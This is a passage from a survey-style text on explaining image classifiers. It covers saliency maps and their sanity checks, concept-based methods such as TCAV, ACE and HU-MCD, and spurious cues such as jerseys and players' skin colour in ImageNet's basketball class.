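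Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only the straight path always gives equal credit to inputs with equal roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, accepts several proofs of this kind but notes that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance. Outside those limits, sensible methods disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, while a method from economics that averages over many paths splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

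SmoothGrad deals with a different problem. Gradient maps look noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's derivative can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people. They therefore add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this *n* times and average the results:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i)$$

where $M_c$ is the gradient map for class *c* and each $g_i$ is a fresh sample of noise. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and more than 50 samples brought little improvement. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by looking at the maps, since nobody knew what a correct map would look like. Three of the five, Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg, also worked on TCAV, so they were partly testing their own method when they showed the maps to the 50 workers.

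Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), doesn't trace influence all the way back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of grids $A^k$. Each grid gets a weight, the average derivative of the class's logit $S_c$ over the grid's *Z* cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

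$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In two networks common at the time, the result has only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the picture as a blurry patch. The patch depends strongly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Kim and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so the 52% does not apply to it. Since a caption and a cab occupy different places, a coarse map might have been enough to tell them apart.

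Selvaraju and colleagues get finer detail by multiplying the patch by a map from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each step of the backward pass. In their own study, this combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks even when both had made the same predictions.

### Scrambled weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They replaced Inception V3's learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the maps for the same photographs. A useful map should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced.

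Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as the model's weights were randomised, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the division between pixels that counted for the label and pixels that counted against it became random almost at once.

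In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network cannot have learned what a handwritten zero looks like. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. SmoothGrad did well here but did not help the workers who judged captioned cabs, so a map can respond to training without being readable.

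Adebayo and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a classifier. They mathematically analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units changes at edges and stays the same in uniform areas, so the map traces outlines even when the network's weights are random. Someone who sees the outline of a bird can easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

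### Replies to the scrambling test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their *A Note about* (2018) examined its results for handwritten digits, which are white on black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black, and integrated gradients gives them zero whatever the weights are. Any two maps of the same digit therefore share many zeros, which pushes their rank correlation close to 1 when the signs are ignored. Without the black pixels, the correlation between the maps before and after the weights were scrambled fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as when the same digit is multiplied by two sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, it fell to zero.

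The later version by Adebayo and colleagues reports the same collapse of the signs, so the remaining disagreement is about what viewers notice. Viewers often don't see the signs at all. Smilkov and colleagues found that ImageNet maps look clearer without them, because a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones. For integrated gradients, removing the signs hides the part of the map that reacts to scrambling.

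Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps for trained and random networks to the test pictures. If a photograph shows one object in the middle, both networks may respond to that object, so correct maps would look similar. The researchers made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group, in this case the espresso. Guided Backprop then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. Like a captioned cab, each picture offered two sources of evidence, and the trained network's maps highlighted the right one, at least in the researchers' own judgement.

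The way the test measures change is part of the problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent result, because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success. Scrambling from the output down also leaves the lower layers intact for a while. If those layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of photographs to see which ones affected the classifier's score, Guided Backprop did better than gradient maps and integrated gradients, though it had ranked below them in the scrambling test.

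These replies weaken the case against Guided Backprop, but they don't justify using it for ordinary photographs of one object. If its map looks the same for a trained and a random network, a viewer cannot use it to find out what the network learned. Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence in any case, because noise also passes, but researchers still rely on it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a classifier with built-in maps, which change a lot when the network's weights are scrambled. It concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although the maps could change that much and still be wrong.

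### Why this class and not that one?

Recent work tries to use maps to answer more precise questions. Elisha and colleagues propose a way to test whether a map explains why a classifier chose "sports car" over "convertible". They black out the most highlighted 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map highlights what separates the classes, "convertible" should become more probable than "sports car" early on. Their other measures do the same for groups of classes, such as all dogs. Blacked-out photographs look unlike anything in the training data, but blurring the pixels or replacing them with noise led to similar trends.

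Many saliency maps highlight much the same pixels in an image even when they are meant to explain different classes. *CASE* (2025) measures the overlap between the most highlighted pixels in maps of the same image for different labels. Its own method subtracts from the gradient for one class whatever it shares with the gradients for classes that the network often confuses with that class.

Such comparisons are most useful for explaining mistakes. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The researchers replaced image features until the network gave the correct label. The bird's head had counted towards "roadrunner", while the area around its foot was decisive for "cactus wren". An ordinary map for "roadrunner" probably would not highlight the foot.

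Concept scores have the same gap. Stripes may raise the zebra and tiger logits equally, in which case they don't explain why the label is "zebra" and not "tiger". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divides the difference between two logits among automatically found concepts. This separates concepts that help both classes from those that favour one, and on pairs of ImageNet classes it revealed behaviour that ordinary concept scores did not show. The same kind of comparison could help explain why the eye-disease network graded mild cases too high.

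### Steadier maps, happier viewers

Researchers can also change the network instead of how maps are computed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The resulting maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. However, they became less stable by a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the logits. Adding a layer that blurs the network's early activations recovered some of this stability.

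Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, from 96.3% to 70.8%, and adding blurring lowered it further to 66.6%. On two sets of smaller pictures, accuracy fell by about ten points. The networks did resist attacks better. The method doesn't help explain an existing classifier, because the steadier map belongs to a different network.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. The students rated two statements from 1 to 5, one on whether the map was sufficient to understand the decision and the other on whether they trusted the classification.

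| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Accuracy on the two picture sets in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% and 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% and 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% and 80.8% |

The students trusted the less accurate networks more. They weren't necessarily mistaken, because they rated single classifications and didn't know which network was which. But their ratings show how much a pleasant map can affect trust, regardless of how often the network is right. The researchers never asked the students questions about a network that had right or wrong answers.

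Rankings have a similar limit. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of artworks they thought relevant to a term such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven kinds of map. Their rankings measure how well the maps match people's expectations. If a model recognised the Virgin Mary by a gold background, participants would rank an accurate map below a misleading one that highlighted her figure.

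*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) has a more demanding design. Its maps come from models that take a text prompt and highlight the matching parts of a picture. The researchers showed 31 maps to each of 200 people from 21 countries, using pictures that contained at least two kinds of object. Participants didn't see the prompts. They judged from each map which object was the target, and learned the answer only after replying. As in the test with captioned cabs, their answers can be marked right or wrong. The task is easier than the cab test, though, because people can find the object a map highlights without understanding why a classifier chose its label.

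### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that matched the people's emotions. They had deliberately used a common analysis that ran a huge number of tests without correcting for how many there were. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that saliency maps are only one example. It cites work in which probes extract information from random networks with high accuracy. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into candidate concepts, also find seemingly meaningful concepts in untrained networks. Even methods that intervene on a network's activations can produce an explanation of a random network.

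In their own demonstration, researchers fed 300 film reviews to a language model with random weights. A probe could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive. This is possible because a random network still passes on much of what is in its input, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights, and reporting only results that clearly differ from those on the copies. They consider this a minimal test. For probes, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

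TCAV's significance test doesn't check whether a score depends on what the network learned, because it varies the random pictures and leaves the network alone. In the last layer before the logits of an untrained network, the zebra logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Its gradient is therefore the same for every photograph, and any concept vector scores either 0 or 1, depending on the random weights. Since all 500 runs use the same pictures of stripes, their vectors will resemble each other, and the average score will probably be far enough from 0.5 to pass the test. "Striped" could then be significant for "zebra" even though the network is untrained. Comparing the network with copies that have different random weights would expose this, because about half of them would also score 1.

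The caption experiment is better evidence for TCAV than its significance test, since the cucumber scores had to follow differences between trained networks. However, it covers only three classes and doesn't resolve a problem that Méloux and colleagues describe. A network often has several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself, so several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. A cab with a correct caption may be such a case. If the network can label the image from either the cab or the caption, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, and each test alone would suggest that the missing part was irrelevant.

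## How ACE finds the parts of a police van

The captioned cab images had only two concepts to test, the picture and the caption. An ordinary photograph of a police van contains wheels, windows, lettering, paint, road and sky, and TCAV tests only the concepts that an analyst thinks of and finds example pictures for. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted a method that didn't rely on an analyst to choose the concepts, because people may not think of the right ones. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), needs only a trained classifier and some photographs of a class. It extracts candidate concepts from the photographs and ranks them with TCAV.

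### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception V3 and 100 random ImageNet classes, with 50 training photographs per class. For "police van", ACE first cuts each photograph into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. That makes 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 in total. Some are useless, such as half a bumper with a strip of road. They accepted this because algorithms that segment by meaning need more computing power, and most cannot work at several resolutions.

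Inception V3 only takes images of one size, so ACE surrounds each segment with grey and stretches it to fit, ignoring its proportions. The network then computes the segment's activations at mixed_8, a late layer. This layer was the best compromise between earlier layers, which were better at matching textures and colours, and later ones, which were better at matching objects.

Each segment is now a point in activation space, and ACE sorts the points into 25 groups with an algorithm called K-means. K-means places 25 centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats this until the groups settle. It tries to minimise the total squared distance

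$$\sum_i \left\| a_i - c_{k(i)} \right\|^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activations of segment *i* and $c_{k(i)}$ is the centre of its group. ACE then keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centre, which leaves at most 1,000 of the original 7,250.

ACE also drops rare groups. A group survives if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more segments than photographs (here, more than 50).
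- There are more than twice as many segments as photographs (here, more than 100).

These sizes only make sense if they refer to the groups before ACE trims them to 40. Asphalt passes easily because nearly every police van stands on it, but grass that appears in only one photograph fails.

Finally, ACE uses the segments in each surviving group as the example pictures for TCAV and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores for "police van".

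### Tyres, lettering and carousel lights

The important concepts for "police van" included the tyre, the police logo and the lettering "Police". Asphalt was not important, although it appears in the photographs about as reliably as tyres do. A method based only on how common features are would have listed both.

For "carousel", ACE returned lights, poles and seats as separate concepts, and the lights mattered more than the seats. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball.

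ACE returns unnamed groups of segments, and Ghorbani and colleagues call their labels subjective interpretations. The carousel segments they call "lights" might have scored highly because of their glow or colour. Since TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, the ranking doesn't show that lights raise the carousel logit more than seats do.

Flashing lights are a common example of what a network might use to recognise an emergency vehicle. Ghorbani and colleagues do not mention them for police vans, but Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) report a result for ambulances in *What do You Mean?*. They computed SmoothGrad maps for 300 pictures, themselves named the things in the highlighted areas, and measured how strongly each was associated with the network's label. In a network fine-tuned to tell ambulances from moving vans, "light" came first, with an association of 0.61 on a scale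 from 0 to 1. In the original ImageNet network, "stripe" came first with 0.50.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because it relies on one of the two kinds of map that did not help people judge captioned cabs, and the researchers did not test whether removing the lights changed the label. When they ran ACE on the fine-tuned network, ACE missed the lights and returned mostly colours, wheels and road.

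Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, had trouble with ambulances too. When they used 50 photographs, the number that Ghorbani and colleagues had found sufficient, most of ACE's concepts fell on the background. They fixed this by using Grad-CAM to mask out everything but the most relevant areas before running ACE. For a fire engine, their version found the grill, bumper, wheel and ladder, but no lights. However, ACE cannot find a concept in an area that Grad-CAM has wrongly removed.

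### Spotting the odd segment

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's concepts make sense to people, using 30 participants. In the first test, each question showed six images, one of which didn't belong. Participants found the odd one out in 99% of the questions about ACE's concepts and 97% of those about concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

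In the second test, participants saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from photographs of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the real concept 95.6% of the time. They also described it in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People evidently find it easier to see that the segments belong together than to agree on what they have in common.

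In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues used a harder task in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* to compare ACE with their own successor to it, HU-MCD, and with an earlier method, MCD. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and matched the region to up to three of five concepts from the same class, or to none. Ten examples illustrated each concept. The 41 participants gave 205 answers per method.

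| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that participants found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

ACE's scores of 99% and 43% are largely compatible, because six segments can look alike even if another concept from the same class looks much like them, and that similarity lowers the score only on the harder task. The 99% therefore supports the narrower claim that the segments within a concept resemble one another. The harder task is closer to what someone does when using an explanation to understand a new picture.

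### Removing the top five concepts

To test whether the network uses the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures from research on saliency maps. The *smallest sufficient concepts* are the smallest set of concepts from which the network can predict the class. The *smallest destroying concepts* are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

Finding these sets exactly would require testing many combinations, since 25 concepts allow 53,130 different sets of five. The researchers instead added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. They took 1,000 validation photographs from the same 100 classes, segmented them as before and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled.

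The top five concepts were enough to restore about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. In a related test, the network often recognised a class from examples of its top four concepts scattered on a blank image.

Because these are interventions, they give better evidence that the labels depend on what ACE found than a TCAV score does. But segment size confounds them. ACE's segments range from a patch of paint to most of a van, and removing a large segment lowers accuracy more than removing a small one, whatever it shows. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore measured accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, using a ResNet-50 and 500 photographs from ten classes, including "police van". When they started from a fully hidden picture and revealed the most important concepts first, ACE did little better than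 a random order.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to ACE because ACE ranks the concepts once for the whole class, while HU-MCD ranks them separately for each photograph. Still, it suggests that segment size may explain part of ACE's original success.

### Three sea surfaces and a grey background

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that ACE can return the same concept more than once. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. They don't know whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them. Either way, duplicates make a ranking harder to read, because "sea" could take up three of the top five places.

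A more basic problem is that the network never saw stretched segments on plain grey during training. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) warns that such inputs are likely to make it behave abnormally. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar problem with blacked-out pixels. In one example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after random parts were hidden, because the pattern of holes had become evidence for that label. Similarly, the activations for a tyre on grey may partly reflect the outline of the cut-out. The removal test has the same problem, since taking out a concept leaves a hole.

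Stretching also discards size. ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. This helps ACE find windows, but it would hide any difference in how the network treats a nearby van and a distant one.

ACE also uses the network's own activations to measure how similar segments are. The advantage is that each group should reflect a similarity in how the network represents the segments. But if a group looks incoherent, an analyst cannot tell whether the clustering failed or the network really does represent those things alike. For example, one group that Balayn and colleagues got for their vehicles mixed pale car sides, sky and road.

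Ghorbani and colleagues found few incoherent concepts, and none in the top five for any of their 100 classes. This is only partly reassuring, because a group of examples with little in common is unlikely to give a concept vector with a consistent effect. The group can therefore get a low score even if it contains segments of something important.

### What HU-MCD changes

HU-MCD addresses several of these problems. It replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned to outline objects from human-annotated masks. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM for much of the improvement in their study with people. But SAM's outlines may not match what the network responds to, because they follow human ideas of objects and parts, while a network may respond to a texture that runs across several of them. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* makes a similar objection to ACE, whose segments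 also do not depend on what the network has learned.

HU-MCD avoids the grey background by passing the photograph through the network together with a mask that marks the segment. At each layer after the first, it discards the activations that depend only on pixels outside the mask. The first layer still processes the full photograph, which lets in a narrow band of the surroundings. Without this band, the method would have to pad the edges of a cut-out tyre, which could erase the tyre's shape. For segments that cover more than a quarter of the photograph, HU-MCD shrinks the mask slightly so that a large area of background doesn't reveal the van's outline.

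ACE's choice of 25 groups was rather arbitrary, and later work has changed it. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, uses 10 by default. HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per photograph, and it also lets each concept span several directions in activation space rather than one.

HU-MCD doesn't use TCAV scores. It splits the last layer's activations $\phi$ into a part $\phi_k$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi_\perp$ that no concept covers. The logit of class *c* is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights $w_c$, so it splits in the same way (leaving out any constant):

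$$S_c = w_c \cdot \phi = \sum_k w_c \cdot \phi_k + w_c \cdot \phi_\perp$$

Suppose the police-van logit is 10, of which lettering contributes 4, tyres 3, asphalt −1 and the remainder 4. An analyst can see that lettering matters more than tyres, that asphalt counts slightly against the label, and that the list of concepts leaves out something important. TCAV scores don't give these amounts. In one example from Grobrügge and colleagues, the concepts reach a completeness of 0.66, leaving about a third unexplained.

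This exact split works only at a layer that feeds directly into the logits. HU-MCD still groups segments by the network's own activations, so some concepts may be incoherent, as Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge. Like ACE, HU-MCD can find concepts that nobody would have thought to test, such as human hands for the class "tailed frog".

### One segment, one concept

K-means puts each segment into exactly one group. If a segment shows blue lettering on a white door, ACE has to file it under lettering or under white paint. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe this as a special case of a more general problem. Let the matrix *A* hold the activations, with one row per image or segment. The aim is to approximate it by

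$$A \approx U V^{\mathsf T}$$

where each column of *V* is a concept vector and each row of *U* lists how much of every concept that image or segment contains. ACE allows a single 1 in each row of *U* and zeros elsewhere. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows any amounts that aren't negative, so the door can be partly lettering and partly white paint. Two later methods, ICE and CRAFT, use NMF.

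Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches on the last layer of a ResNet-50. NMF approximated the activations better, with a relative error of 0.57 against 0.66 for K-means. But ACE's restriction, which K-means applies, made the concepts more consistent when the researchers repeated the analysis on different photographs, with an instability score of 0.08 against 0.14 for NMF.

A good approximation of the activations can still lose what matters for the label. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, started with pictures that a network had classified perfectly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation. For the class "train", accuracy fell to 40%. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions:

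$$\min_{U,V \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| A - U V^{\mathsf T} \right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(U V^{\mathsf T})\big)$$

Here *h* turns activations into class probabilities, KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty can change the explanation considerably. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the body fur first. Most people would expect the head to rank first, but their expectation is not evidence of what the network relies on.

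### Concepts that come with names

People have to name the concepts that all these methods find. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) start with the names instead. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, estimates where each one appears. Their method, LAD, then finds the directions in the classifier's activations that best fit these locations. For electric guitars, the concept "maple neck" marked the neck in every picture they show, whereas FACE's leading concept marked different parts of the guitar in different pictures.

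Naming the concepts makes the explanations only slightly less faithful. Akash and colleagues removed concepts from the activations of an ImageNet network, starting with the most important, and scored each method by how far accuracy fell. LAD scored 0.902 and FACE 0.939, both well ahead of CRAFT (0.808) and ICE (0.545). LAD did best when they added concepts back instead.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a list of attributes in words. A segmentation model finds each attribute in the photographs, and masking similar to HU-MCD's keeps the surroundings out of the concept vectors. ConEx then makes a saliency map for each concept that shows both what the network responded to and where. It outperformed earlier saliency and concept methods in the researchers' tests, some of which used measures they had designed.

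A method that starts from a language model's list of words loses part of what made ACE useful, because it cannot find concepts that the list leaves out. The list is likely to include lettering and a light bar for a police van, but it may not include hands for a frog. ConEx narrows the search further by checking how well the concepts cover the object that the class is named after. This helps to exclude asphalt from the explanation of a police van, but it could also exclude the jersey from the explanation of a basketball.

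## Why the jersey outweighs the ball in basketball images

When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to ImageNet's "basketball" class, the players' jerseys ranked as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. To find out why, they inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them.

The jersey's higher ranking could come from the training photographs, the network or TCAV, which supplies ACE's scores. Jerseys may appear so often in the photographs that any classifier would learn to use them. The network may also rely on them too much, for example by labelling an image "basketball" when it shows a jersey but no ball. Or the ball may matter more to the network, and the jersey may rank first only because of how TCAV computes its scores.

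### Counting jerseys and balls

A count of 48 in a sample of 50 suggests that between 87% and 99% of the class's photographs contain a jersey. Ghorbani and colleagues give no count for the ball, so their figure doesn't show that jerseys are the more reliable sign. ImageNet's labelling procedure suggests they aren't. According to *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), the dataset's makers collected pictures from search engines and asked workers to confirm that each one contained the object it was meant to show. For this class the object is the ball, so nearly every photograph should show one, even if it is small or partly hidden.

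Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) come closest to a ball count in *Best of both worlds*, noting that many of the class's photographs contain only the ball. This is compatible with a jersey appearing in 48 of the 50 sampled photographs. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class. If the sample is exactly representative, about 50 of them would lack a jersey. At the edge of the sample's margin of error, up to about 175 would.

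A useful cue also has to be rare in other classes. Asphalt, which ACE did not rank as important for police vans, appears under other vehicles too. Basketball jerseys are probably rare in images of other classes. They are also larger than the ball in most photographs of a game, and several players wear them. This makes jerseys a useful cue for a network to learn, as arms may have been for dumbbells.

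*Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a similar case. Most of the training photographs for "soup bowl" show a bowl filled with food, and the classifier seems to have learned to detect mainly filled bowls. For "sunglass", it focused on the glasses and the face around them, and gave labels such as "shoe shop" or "loudspeaker" when the face was hidden or missing. The training photographs can thus explain why a network learned a cue, but the network may still depend on it too much.

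### How a tiny effect can win

Because a TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, a tiny effect can outrank a large one. Here is an invented example with 50 basketball photographs:

| Concept | Derivative of the basketball logit | TCAV score | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey | 0.01 in all 50 photographs | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Ball | 2 in 45 photographs, −0.1 in the other 5 | 0.90 | 1.79 |

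The jersey ranks first, although the ball's average effect is 179 times as large. The jersey's lead is also fragile, because lowering every jersey derivative by 0.02 would cut its score from 1 to 0.

Schrouff and colleagues ran into the same limitation with real photographs. They computed concept vectors for the ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop at the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet classifier. On 100 basketball photographs, all four concepts had a TCAV score of 1, so the scores could not rank them. The researchers then applied their own measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which combines TCAV with integrated gradients. It starts from the activations $a'$ of a baseline, here a white image, and moves gradually to those of the photograph:

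$$\text{ICS}_C(x) = \big(f_l(x) - a'\big) \cdot v_C \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + \alpha\,(f_l(x) - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, d\alpha$$

The factor before the integral is the distance between the photograph and the white image in the direction of the concept. The integral is the average rate at which the network's probability of "basketball" changes in that direction between the two images. Their product estimates how much of the change in probability is due to the concept. By this measure, the ball had the largest effect, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey.

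Schrouff and colleagues used a different network, a different layer and concept pictures they had chosen themselves, so their result does not directly refute ACE's ranking. However, they report consistent results for three other networks and with a black baseline. Their reversed ranking is a good reason to doubt that the jersey outweighs the ball, but not to doubt that the jersey matters.

A high TCAV score alone is weak evidence that a concept matters at all. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in pictures where the bars were red or green regardless of their direction. The network classified every test picture correctly without needing colour, but colour still passed the significance test at two of the three layers. *Cause and Effect* (2021) gives a similar example, a network trained on captioned pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat".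 But the derivative of the dog output towards that caption was positive for every picture in the test.

Entanglement may add to the problem, because the jersey's score could include part of the ball's effect. ACE computes its vectors from cut-out segments, which should keep most balls out of the jersey examples. But the network may have learned to represent jerseys and balls similarly because they so often appeared together in its training images.

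### Four concepts on a blank image

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested their concepts without using derivatives. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. Inception V3 classified over 80% of these images correctly in 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and over 40% in more than half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes, although the paper gives it as 0.001%.

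Ghorbani and colleagues say that basketball jerseys are among the concepts that seemed to be enough for the network to predict the label, although they give no separate success rate for basketball. This suggests that the network can predict "basketball" from jerseys without the normal arrangement of a game. That is better evidence than the ranking that the network overuses jerseys.

However, the blank background makes the test easy. The classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, and even weak evidence for basketball can be enough when nothing else is in the image. In a photograph of a sports shop, shelves and shoes would count towards other labels. Comparing the most important concepts with randomly chosen segments from the same class would be more informative than comparing them with guessing, because it would show whether they work better than other pieces of a basketball photograph.

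The test gives little evidence about whether jerseys are necessary, because a ball alone might get the same label. To test necessity, researchers would have to remove only the jerseys from real photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues did remove concepts from photographs, but their main result comes from removing the top five concepts together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the jersey.

Stock and Cisse provide independent evidence, though only from one basketball photograph. They used LIME, which hides random combinations of regions in a photograph and fits a weighted sum to the changes in the network's output. The most important regions for a ResNet-101 showed a player's jersey and skin, followed by the ball. LIME takes the size of an effect into account, so the sign-counting problem cannot explain this order.

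### The players' skin colour

Stock and Cisse were mainly interested in whether the network had learned to associate basketball with race. They altered photographs in small steps designed to make the network change its label. Photographs that kept the label "basketball" after ten steps served as "prototypes", which fit the network's idea of the class well. Those that lost it after one step served as "criticisms", which fit it badly. The researchers then looked at who appeared in a selection of each:

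| Photographs | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 53% | about 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The researchers also collected pairs of photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the players' skin colour. The network labelled every photograph with a black player "basketball" and gave the others different labels. This supports what the prototypes suggest, but the pairs don't isolate skin colour completely, because the researchers chose them and the players' clothes or the setting may also have differed.

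The basketball training photographs seem balanced on their own, but Stock and Cisse suspect that the network learned the association because black people appear more often in them than in the other classes. If so, nobody could have found the problem by counting people in the basketball photographs alone.

Schrouff and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B3 for the same bias. Its TCAV scores were 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender, but the ICS values for both were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. However, the linear classifier for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game concepts, so its vector may not represent skin colour well. Schrouff and colleagues also warn that their result does not prove the absence of bias.

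### Bird feeders, graffiti and car wheels

Three larger searches show that many other ImageNet classes have such cues. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which only tend to appear with it. Fingers, for instance, are a spurious feature of "band aid". By this definition, a jersey is a spurious feature of "basketball", however reliable a cue it is.

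The researchers started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because single activations in the last layers of such networks often correspond to things people can recognise. For each class, they picked the five activations that contributed most to the logit. Workers viewed the photographs in which each activation was highest, with the relevant areas highlighted, and judged whether it responded to the object, a separate object or the background. The researchers note that this approach may miss cues such as race and gender, which don't occupy a particular place in the image.

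Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes in *Spuriosity Rankings*. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked only for harmful cues, which they define as cues that trigger the label even when the object is absent.

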